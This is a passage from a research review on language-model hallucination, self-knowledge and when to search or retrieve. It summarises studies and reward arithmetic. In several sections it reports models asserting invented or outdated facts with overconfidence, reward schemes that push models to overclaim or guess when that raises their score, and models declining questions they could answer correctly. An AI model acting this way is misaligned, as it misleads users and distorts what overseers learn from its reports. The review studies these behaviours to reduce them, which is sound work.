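Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model that has often read his name next to "Chicago" may give Chicago as his birthplace. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated error, because the model draws on something it learned about the name. In an unassociated error, the name hardly affects the answer. To separate the two, they had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements, then blocked its attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as an associated error if blocking the name changed the predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. The model made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

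They then tested how well several measures distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the name (page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Best probe | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Popularity scored close to 0.5 on associated errors, so the names in these errors were about as popular as the ones the model got right, and the comparison nearly holds popularity fixed. The model's confidence in its answer did not help separate these errors from correct answers either. The probe's low score is less surprising, because Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended on the name as strongly as correct answers do.

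Training the model to decline questions had the same problem. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new ones, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on 1,000 associated errors, it declined only 33% of new ones.

But even in the most popular of three groups of names, the model made unassociated errors more often (34% of the time) than associated ones (14%). It was right 52% of the time.

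Fame alone doesn't seem to cause the associated errors. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in about 40 to 70% of wrong answers, the model named something more popular than the correct answer. That is weak evidence that models favour famous names, since the figure would be about 50% if wrong answers were no more popular than right ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested questions with a right and a wrong candidate scientist, and found that every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. One GPT model's error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The errors came from links between a scientist and a particular attribute, such as an institution or an award. A link of this kind may also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper from his own field.

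### Invented names

An invented name can resemble many real ones. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so a model that gives any information about one of them is almost certainly making it up.

Some of their questions ask whether the thing exists, while others, such as what a term means, assume that it does. The table shows how often five of the 23 models treated invented terms as real.

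| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

Both questions contain the same term, so its familiarity can't explain the difference. The Gemini models could apparently recognise most of the terms as invented, but often answered anyway when the question presumed that they were real. A general tendency to answer "no" to questions about existence could produce some of the difference. The comparison doesn't show that familiar parts make a name more misleading, because all the names had familiar parts.

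The models that declined most often, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more questions about common, real concepts, so some of their success came from general caution. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often did better on invented names, probably because the search found nothing. Brzezinka's probes could separate real names from invented ones even in models that never declined, so a model's activations may already contain the difference, but the model may need a search to act on it.

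### Facts that have changed

When a fact changes after training, a model can be familiar with the subject and confident in an answer that used to be right. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested six small open-weight models on 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company, such as who coaches Paris Saint-Germain. They tried to predict whether the answer had changed since each model's training ended. Existing methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness performed close to chance, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. A probe trained to detect changed facts scored 0.80 to 0.93.

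The probe had an advantage, because it was the only linear probe they trained for this task. A fairer rival is a formula that ignores the model and uses only how often the post changed hands before training ended:

chance of a change = 1 − exp(−changes per year × years since training ended).

For a coaching job that gets a new holder every two years on average, the chance of a change within three years is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. For a post that gets a new holder every ten years on average, it is 26%. The formula had an AUROC of 0.709 on questions about posts with at least one earlier change, compared with 0.905 for the probe.

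Elbadry and colleagues also held fame fixed by giving identical questions to pairs of models whose training had ended at different times. They chose facts that had changed between the two dates, so only the older model's knowledge was out of date. In every pair, the older model got the higher probe score in at least 97.5% of cases. Fame can't explain this, but differences in the probes' scales may have contributed, because each model had its own probe and the separation between models was cleaner than any probe achieved within one model. The probe also reads the activations at the first word of the answer, so the result doesn't show that the model has this information when it decides whether to search.

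A search can correct an outdated answer only if the model uses the results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) describes an assistant that had to check in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

Answering incorrectly after a search seems to be a more common problem than failing to search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; since updated with experiments from August 2026) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after training. Walters and colleagues report that the models searched on 87.5 to 93.9% of these questions, but Kale found that they answered only 61 to 71% correctly. When a separate system gave them Google results, they answered 85 to 91% correctly, so most of the answers were available. On 783 questions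 about older facts, search made the models more accurate but also inflated their confidence.

Kale's questions used the present tense and words such as "currently", which may have prompted the models to search. *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns that models may not recognise a question as time-sensitive when the wording doesn't indicate it. Some models also give too early a date for the end of their training and make up events from long after it.

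Walters and colleagues found that answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when a model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. The questions in the two groups may have differed, but a more direct test gave a similar result. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page itself, it endorsed an athlete's old club in 14 of 50 cases, and it had not opened a page in any of those 14. It made no such mistakes when the page was already in the prompt.

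### Misjudging how much time has passed

Information can also go out of date within a conversation. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations that end with a question about something the assistant has already looked up or done. Each has three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last question. The earlier result is available in all three, but may be seconds old in one and much older in another.

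People judged whether the assistant should call a tool again or answer from the earlier result, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored each model by averaging how often it called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it didn't when they preferred a direct answer. A model that calls a tool in 80% of the cases where people wanted a call and 60% of the cases where they preferred a direct answer scores (0.8 + 0.4)/2, or 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

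Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%, partly because most models then called tools more often in both groups. The Qwen3 models quoted a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may use the number of messages as a rough sign of age.

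A reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect. More detailed rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on people's preferences produced large gains in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Newer models may do better, and the scores measure agreement with people rather than whether the information had changed.

### Obscure names with a known answer

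If a model has learned one fact about an obscure subject, relying on familiarity would make it search or decline when it could have answered. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that large models have learned many such facts. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the text that came before it in the article. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, and the rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points.

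The same models failed to recall 25 to 33% of the facts when they had to answer ordinary questions without reasoning. On these questions, the gap between popular and rare facts often exceeded 25 points. Some of the difference between storage and recall comes from how they were defined. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tests, but it counted as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. Two of those questions also reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of which club the band first played at.

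This makes familiarity a better guide than storage alone would suggest. A model that declined to give an immediate answer about an obscure subject would often be right, because it couldn't have recalled the fact directly. But reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly, so a quick decision to search could still be premature. The experiment measured only recall. A direct test would count how often models search for obscure facts they can recall.

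### Self-assessment after learning new facts

Developers can correct outdated answers by training a model on the new facts, but its judgement of what it knows may not keep up. Fu and colleagues measured this by asking models "Can you answer this question correctly?" before they answered. The answerability score, J, compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

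If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, J is 0.75. A J above 0.5 counts as a judgement that the model can answer. The illusion rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that the model judged it could answer, and the omission rate is the share of correctly answered questions that it judged it could not.

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, which means they trained them further, on question-and-answer pairs. The table shows the results on other questions.

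| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 |

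Accuracy rose in all seven models and AUROC fell in six, but only Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC fell by a large amount. The two smallest models had AUROCs close to chance from the start, and the other three fell by between 0.026 and 0.042. In a separate experiment, the 3B model's AUROC fell to 0.519 again, and the 7B model's fell further than before, from 0.735 to 0.592.

The effect on confidence differed between models. The 3B model made more of both errors, with illusions rising from 8% to 18% and omissions from 68% to 86%. The 7B model became more cautious, while the 32B model's illusions rose from 62% to 73%. Training the models on yes-or-no judgements after they had learned the facts raised AUROC above its original level in all seven models and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

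Other studies find that updating a model damages its self-assessment. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. In one setting, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 14.7 points and a gentler method raised it by 9.1. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports a related loss in two model families, without a matching loss of accuracy.

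However, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that calibration suffered most when the training data contained facts the model already knew, so new facts may not be the main cause. As the model trained on these known facts, its accuracy soon stopped rising but its confidence kept growing. After training on unknown facts, the model's confidence differed more clearly between right and wrong answers.

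### Where the judgement appears and what changes it

To locate the judgement inside the model, Fu and colleagues corrupted the name in each question, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the original yes-or-no judgement. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring activations had the most effect about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and other model sizes showed a similar pattern. Earlier research had located factual recall about a third of the way through. Fu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the judgement is separate from recall.

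The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The figure for recall comes from an earlier study, not from the same models and questions. The late effect also appears mainly at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write "yes" or "no", so it may partly reflect producing any yes-or-no reply. Fu and colleagues caution that the location depends on the prompt and the method.

They also tested how written reasoning affects the judgement. They had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to maths problems, then showed it more and more of each solution, asking each time whether it could solve the problem. J moved towards 1 on problems where the model eventually said "yes" and towards 0 where it eventually said "no". The reported AUROC also rose, but it measures how well J predicted the model's own final "yes" or "no", so a model could become certain of a wrong judgement and still score well.

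A later experiment did use correct solutions as the standard, with a version of the model trained to judge itself. On 440 problems, the AUROC of its judgements rose from 0.60 with only the question to 0.74 with three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.91 with all of it. Reasoning made this version's judgements more accurate as well as more extreme. Much of the gain came at the end, when the model could assess a finished solution instead of predicting whether it would find one.

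The trained version also responded to cues that were largely unrelated to whether it was right. Fu and colleagues put short texts that did not contain the answer in front of 1,460 factual questions.

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Related but incorrect sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

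Incorrect sentences made the model more confident that it could answer, while its accuracy fell slightly. Unrelated words made it much less confident, although its accuracy rose slightly. Another test used questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. J averaged 0.41 when the model's wrong answers varied the most and 0.81 when it nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

These results resemble the effects of priming and of wrong fragments on people's feeling of knowing. Fu and colleagues started from Koriat's theory, but they say their training objective "does not instantiate or validate that cognitive process". They didn't run the cue tests on the model before training, so the training may have created the sensitivity to cues.

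### Training the judgement along with the facts

Their remedy has three stages. The first teaches the model the facts while changing as little else as possible. The model writes 32 answers to each question in its own words. If it names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the program replaces only her name with Jane Austen's, and the model is trained only on the corrected name. The researchers save copies of the model during this training.

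In the second stage, they train a separate set of added weights to predict whether each saved copy can answer each question. The correct prediction for the same question may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so memorising one label per question won't work.

The third stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and learns from the points they earn. It writes some reasoning, gives a "yes" or "no" judgment of whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. On a question it can answer, "yes" with a correct answer earns 2 points and "no" loses 1. On a question it can't answer, "yes" with a wrong answer loses 2 points and "no" with a valid explanation earns 0.5.

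These rewards favour answering. Let p be the chance that the model can answer, and assume that it answers correctly whenever it can. The average reward is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 for saying "yes" and 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p for saying "no". "Yes" has the higher average reward when p is above 2.5/5.5, or about 45%. When p is between about 45% and 50%, the model therefore maximises its average reward by claiming that it can answer, even though it is more likely to be wrong.

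The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions that it hadn't seen in training.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts did much worse, cutting accuracy to 54.6% and AUROC to 0.519, although AUROC averaged 0.627 across three other runs. Most of the improvement in judgement came from the second stage. Even after the third stage, the model still judged that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong.

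EliCal, a rival method that trains models to express their confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model but lowered accuracy to 62.2%. The main advantage of the three-stage method is therefore that its judgement stays accurate after the model is updated. When Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts in turn, the AUROC of a judgement trained only after the first batch fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while that of one retrained after each batch stayed near 0.80. The gain was much smaller when they repeated the whole procedure on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.629 to 0.647.

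## Methods for deciding when to retrieve or ask

Developers can improve a model's decisions about when to search by adding a gate that controls whether a search happens, or by training the model itself. Most gates control retrieval, in which a program searches a collection such as Wikipedia and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Some gates use only the question, and some use the model's answer. Others, such as MeCo, Probe&Prefill and Brzezinka's familiarity probe, use the model's activations.

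### Gates that read only the question

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a gate that is an explicit familiarity rule. Given a question such as who directed a certain film, it works in three steps:

1. Look up how many views the film's Wikipedia page gets per month.
2. Compare that number with a threshold for questions about directors, chosen in advance to give the most right answers on practice questions.
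3. If the film falls below the threshold, retrieve a passage and add it to the prompt. Otherwise, let the model answer alone.

They tested the rule on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 relationships, such as director, occupation and capital city. Retrieving for every question changed GPT-3's answers from right to wrong on 10% of all questions and from wrong to right on another 17%. The retrieved passage contained the answer in only 14% of the cases where retrieval hurt, against 88% of those where it helped. The best version of the rule, which combined retrieval with background passages that GPT-3 wrote itself, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 percentage points better than any method that treated every question alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they answered so few questions correctly without retrieval that retrieving nearly every time was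 already the best policy.

The separate thresholds partly account for what the question asks about its subject. For example, models often got the country of an obscure place right, perhaps by inferring it from the name. But the rule doesn't distinguish between an obscure film whose director the model can name and one whose director it can't.

In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 27 features in seven groups. Besides page views, they counted how often a name appears in a large collection of text and how many facts a public database holds about it. They also trained a small language model to sort questions into types, such as comparisons, counts and questions that need several facts. A classifier uses these features to predict whether to retrieve. Computing the features takes so little work that producing the final answer accounts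 for more than 99% of the computation.

### Gates that read the model's answer

A gate based on uncertainty needs the model to answer the question once without retrieval, so that the program can measure how uncertain the model was about each token. The usual measure is entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible tokens. One simple gate uses the highest entropy in the answer. If a classifier judges that value too high, the program retrieves a passage and the model answers again.

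Other methods, such as the semantic entropy method that Brzezinka tested, sample several answers and measure how well they agree, although a model may make the same mistake in several of them.

More elaborate systems check for uncertainty while the model writes. DRAGIN, for example, retrieves when the model is uncertain about an important word, ignoring words such as "the". It builds the search query from the parts of the text the model was attending to, and it can retrieve several times in one answer.

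### Accuracy, retrievals and computing

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in three of the datasets mostly need one fact, while those in the other three, including 2WikiMultiHopQA, need several. Marina and colleagues then tested their question-only gates on the same questions. The table combines the two studies. A response counts as right if it contains the correct answer. The computing figures are for Natural Questions only, with the popularity gate's figure set to 1.

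| Method | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average of six | Retrievals per question | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 63.6% | 31.8% | 32.8% | 0 | not given |
| Always retrieve once | 61.0% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 1.00 | not given |
| Popularity | 63.2% | 35.6% | 38.5% | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Question type | 64.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| Highest entropy | 65.0% | 37.6% | 39.3% | 0.82 | 1.5 |
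| Agreement between samples | 64.0% | 38.4% | 39.4% | 0.83 | 5.8 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6% | 45.6% | 41.1% | 2.51 | 14.4 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 73.6% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 0.67 | not given |

Marina and colleagues conclude that features that need little compute match uncertainty estimates for deciding when to retrieve. On average they nearly do, but mainly because gates based on either one come close to always retrieving. On five of the six datasets, the popularity gate retrieved for at least 84% of questions and the entropy gate for at least 73%.

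TriviaQA is the better test because always retrieving made the model worse there. The popularity gate retrieved for 15% of the questions and did slightly worse than never retrieving, while the entropy gate retrieved for 22% and did slightly better. The gates differed by nine questions out of 500, which is weak evidence that self-assessment is better. Both did far worse than making the best choice in hindsight.

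Cues that take little compute fall further behind on questions that need several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN beat the popularity gate by 10 points. This advantage more likely comes from searching again with a new query after finding the first fact than from judging the model's knowledge better. DRAGIN's AUROC for detecting whether the model could answer alone was 0.46 on that dataset, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.62 for the highest entropy.

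The gates were less reliable on new kinds of question. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained each uncertainty gate on one dataset and tested it on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. But the gates often became much worse at identifying what the model knew, and they tended to retrieve more. The extra retrieval may have limited the effect of these errors on answer accuracy, since retrieving too often does little harm on most of these datasets.

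### When a gate is worth its cost

An adaptive gate should outperform a fixed policy that uses the same resources. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, using the probability of the model's first answer as the gate's score. The fixed policies retrieved the same number of passages for every question, or for a random share of questions.

They also proved a limit on how much any gate can improve accuracy. If retrieval turns a share r of answers from wrong to right and a share h from right to wrong, a perfect gate beats the better of always retrieving and never retrieving by exactly the smaller of r and h. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, searching a large index of Wikipedia corrected 14.7% of answers and spoiled 13.2%, so a perfect gate could add 13.2 percentage points. When the program searched only a small set of passages chosen for each question,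 retrieval corrected 33.7% and spoiled 3.7%, so a gate could add at most 3.7 points over always retrieving.

With an average limit of two passages per question, the real gate added 5.1 points in the Wikipedia case and 1.1 with the small sets. When the limit was half a passage per question, it helped in every setting because it gave the few available passages to the questions where the model was least confident. But confidence hardly predicted whether the model would benefit from five passages instead of one, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.58.

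These comparisons leave out the time the model spends on its first answer. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the first answer took about 107 milliseconds, while retrieving one Wikipedia passage and answering from it took 132, so a gate choosing between them would have to skip retrieval on about 81% of questions to save any time. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took equally long, the gate kept most of its advantage with the Wikipedia index but did worse than the fixed policies with the small sets.

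A gate that uses only the question avoids this drawback, which is a stronger argument for familiarity cues than their accuracy is. The researchers didn't test such a gate, though.

### Stronger models

The 2025 comparisons used a small model. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested a retrieval gate on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, using 500 newly selected questions from each of the same six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. The program retrieved five passages if that confidence was below a threshold chosen on separate questions.

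The models' stated confidence was far too high. GPT-5.5's averaged 0.85, but its answers exactly matched the reference on only 36% of questions. Exact matching also rejects some correct answers. The best confidence threshold for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 1.0, so the program retrieved unless the model stated a confidence of 1.0. Low confidence predicted which questions would benefit from retrieval with an AUROC of 0.63, only slightly better than chance.

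The table uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve for as many questions, chosen at random | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

The gate used 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving but 28.2% more tokens, because of the provisional answers. Its advantage in F1 may also come partly from something other than skipping retrieval. With GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions, it skipped retrieval for only six of the 500 questions but scored 0.034 higher than always retrieving. Six questions can raise the average by at most 0.012, so most of that gain must have another cause, such as the different procedure or random variation between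 runs. After correction for multiple tests, the gate was significantly better than always retrieving in two of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and significantly worse in one.

Stronger models therefore don't seem to make this kind of gate much better. A stronger model can answer more questions without retrieval, so it can skip more retrievals, but it still needs a good way to identify which ones.

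### Teaching the decision by example

Developers can train the model to signal that it needs to retrieve, instead of adding a gate. Self-RAG, from 2023, was an early example. *RetrievalQA* (2024) describes it as a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to write special "reflection tokens". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Shin et al., 2026) says these tokens indicate whether the model needs to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the answer.

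Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, trained models to choose between their own knowledge and a tool at each step of a longer task. They built more than 3,000 examples from questions that mix easy and hard parts. A question might ask for a fact that rarely changes, such as who runs Apple, along with one that changes often, such as the company's latest chip. They built each example as follows:

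1. GPT-4o splits the question into steps and labels each one as needing a tool or not, guided by the answers and labels in the original dataset.
2. The researchers discard questions whose steps all have the same label, so every example contains a contrast.
3. GPT-4o works through the steps, either reasoning from memory or calling a tool. The tools can run code, search the web or ask the user.
4. GPT-4o adds a sentence to each step explaining why it does or doesn't need a tool.

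Qian and colleagues then fine-tuned five models to continue these examples from one tool result to the next tool call. The table shows results for two of the models, before and after training, on tasks like those in the training data and on two datasets that weren't in the training data. The models could already use the tools before training.

| Model | Task | Calls before | Calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
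|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Competition maths | 3.90 | 0.60 | 13.3% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Changing facts | 1.67 | 1.00 | 49.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition maths | 1.93 | 0.88 | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Changing facts | 2.05 | 1.05 | 56.0% | 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | School maths (new) | 3.56 | 0.45 | 55.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School maths (new) | 2.53 | 0.76 | 83.2% | 83.4% |
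| Mistral 7B | New and obscure facts (new) | 6.46 | 0.99 | 10.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | New and obscure facts (new) | 4.03 | 1.06 | 16.5% | 29.9% |

Training also taught the models to ask people for missing information. When given vague requests that left out two to four details, the trained Llama 3.1 8B recovered 81% of the most important missing details, compared with 55% before training. It asked 3.8 questions per request, about as many as before, so it seems to have asked better ones. GPT-4o asked 1.2 questions per request and recovered 41%.

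It is less clear that SMART improves self-assessment. GPT-4o labelled the steps once, and every model learned from the same labels, even though one model may need a tool for a calculation that another can do without one. The trained models may have learned which kinds of step usually need a tool. All five made between 1.00 and 1.05 searches per question about changing facts, which looks more like a useful general rule than a separate judgement about each question. The accuracy of one larger model, Mistral Small, also fell from 76.0% to 69.8% on competition maths.

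### Penalising searches

Reinforcement learning can fit the decision to the model being trained because it rewards the results of that model's own choices. However, Zeng and colleagues found that a reward based only on the final answer can increase tool calls. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with such a reward, and within 50 training steps it was searching on nearly every question. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough information.

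Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each search can train a model to skip searches it needs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and each search subtracts 0.25. The model can answer one question from memory, but can only guess at another unless it searches twice. The table gives invented chances of success and the resulting average rewards.

| Question and choice | Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty for every search | Penalty for unneeded searches |
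|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: answer alone | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Known: search once | 97% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Unknown: guess | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unknown: search twice | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, the model learns to search on both questions. With a penalty for every search, it correctly stops searching on the known question. But it also learns to guess on the unknown one, because two searches lose 0.5 points in penalties and gain only 0.4 from higher accuracy. Its accuracy on that question drops from 50% to 10% while its reward goes up. Tang and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they used a fixed penalty. Searches fell sharply, accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed after about 250 steps.

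The last column follows their solution. During training, the model attempts each question several times without search and several times with it. If it succeeds at least twice without search, it loses points for every search on that question. If it never succeeds without search but sometimes does with it, it loses points only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer. In all other cases, searching carries no penalty. The penalty applies only when the final answer is fully correct, so a model can't score higher by giving a wrong answer with fewer searches.

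The program repeats these attempts as training continues, because the model's knowledge changes. The share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300. Using labels from before training lowered the final accuracy from 45.8% to 42.8%, and introducing the penalty before the model had learned to search well lowered it from 45.8% to 40.9%.

Across seven datasets, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 43.6% and 1.89 searches for the most accurate competing method. A 7-billion-parameter version was slightly less accurate than the same competing method, at 48.7% against 49.8%, but made fewer than half as many searches. Five of the seven datasets were not in the training data, so the method carried over to new questions, although all the questions were factual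 and answerable from Wikipedia. The larger version still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered without searching.

Even a mild penalty may discourage searches. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested a rule that multiplies the reward for an answer by 0.9 if the model used any tool. On the unknown question above, searching would still earn 0.45 points, compared with 0.10 for guessing. Yet the study reports that such a penalty can produce a "tool-shy" model that searches too little. This may be because a model still learning to search gets few right answers that way, and the penalty lowers its reward for searching even further.

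On some tasks, developers want models to search more. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains agents for long research tasks, where finding the right page may take many differently worded queries. Its reward includes a bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30. The agent gets the bonus only if its answer earns some credit, so it can't collect points just by searching.

### Rewarding honest confidence

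Rewards can also train the confidence score itself. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question and states a confidence p. It earns 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is q, the average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p².

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, p, equals its probability of being right, q. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.49 on average if it states 0.7, but only 0.40 if it states 1. Overstating or understating its confidence always lowers its average score. The highest possible average is q², so the model can also score higher by becoming more accurate.

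In a separate version, the model writes a marker when it becomes uncertain during its reasoning. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scores −2 without it and 0 with it. If q is the probability that the answer is right, writing the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), or when q is below about 57%.

Before training, 88.5% of the model's wrong answers came with a confidence above 0.5. After training, only 3.2% did, and accuracy rose slightly. Guo and colleagues then used both signals to trigger retrieval on 2,500 questions from five of the datasets above. The table counts only exact matches with the reference answer.

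| Method | Exact matches | Questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always retrieve | 28.4% | 100% |
| DRAGIN | 32.7% | 76.8% |
| Self-RAG (13 billion parameters) | 8.8% | 29.5% |
| Trained confidence score | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained uncertainty marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |

Better decisions about retrieval probably explain only part of these large gains, because training also made the models better at answering in the required format. In another test, the share of responses ending with a proper answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100% for the version that uses the marker. A fairer comparison would include the trained models with retrieval on every question. Self-RAG's low score is also misleading, because it uses the much older Llama 2 and exact matching rejects a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

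### Scoring that rewards guessing

Ordinary scoring may be part of why models aren't honest about uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements have two causes. A model first learns to imitate text, and where it can't tell true statements from false ones, it will produce some false ones. Developers then tune it to do well on benchmarks, most of which give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the leading benchmarks are scored. They don't expect additional tests for false statements to help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

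The incentive follows from the scoring arithmetic, but how much of the problem it causes is uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about scoring but also lists other causes. For example, people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and changing how benchmarks are scored wouldn't change that preference. Guo and colleagues showed that changing a model's reward reduces overconfidence, but their result doesn't establish whether companies would change their rewards if public benchmarks changed.

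Another objection is that penalising wrong answers can't teach a model to tell which of its answers are wrong. If it can't already tell, the penalty can only make it decline more often, whether or not it knows the answer. Fu and colleagues' training method penalised wrong claims of knowledge, but the resulting model still claimed it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong.

The same scoring that encourages a model without tools to guess encourages a model with tools to search all the time, as Tang and colleagues' first agent did. Penalising wrong answers more heavily would strengthen that tendency, because even a small improvement in accuracy would then justify a search. A reward that discourages both guesses and needless searches has to include a penalty for each.

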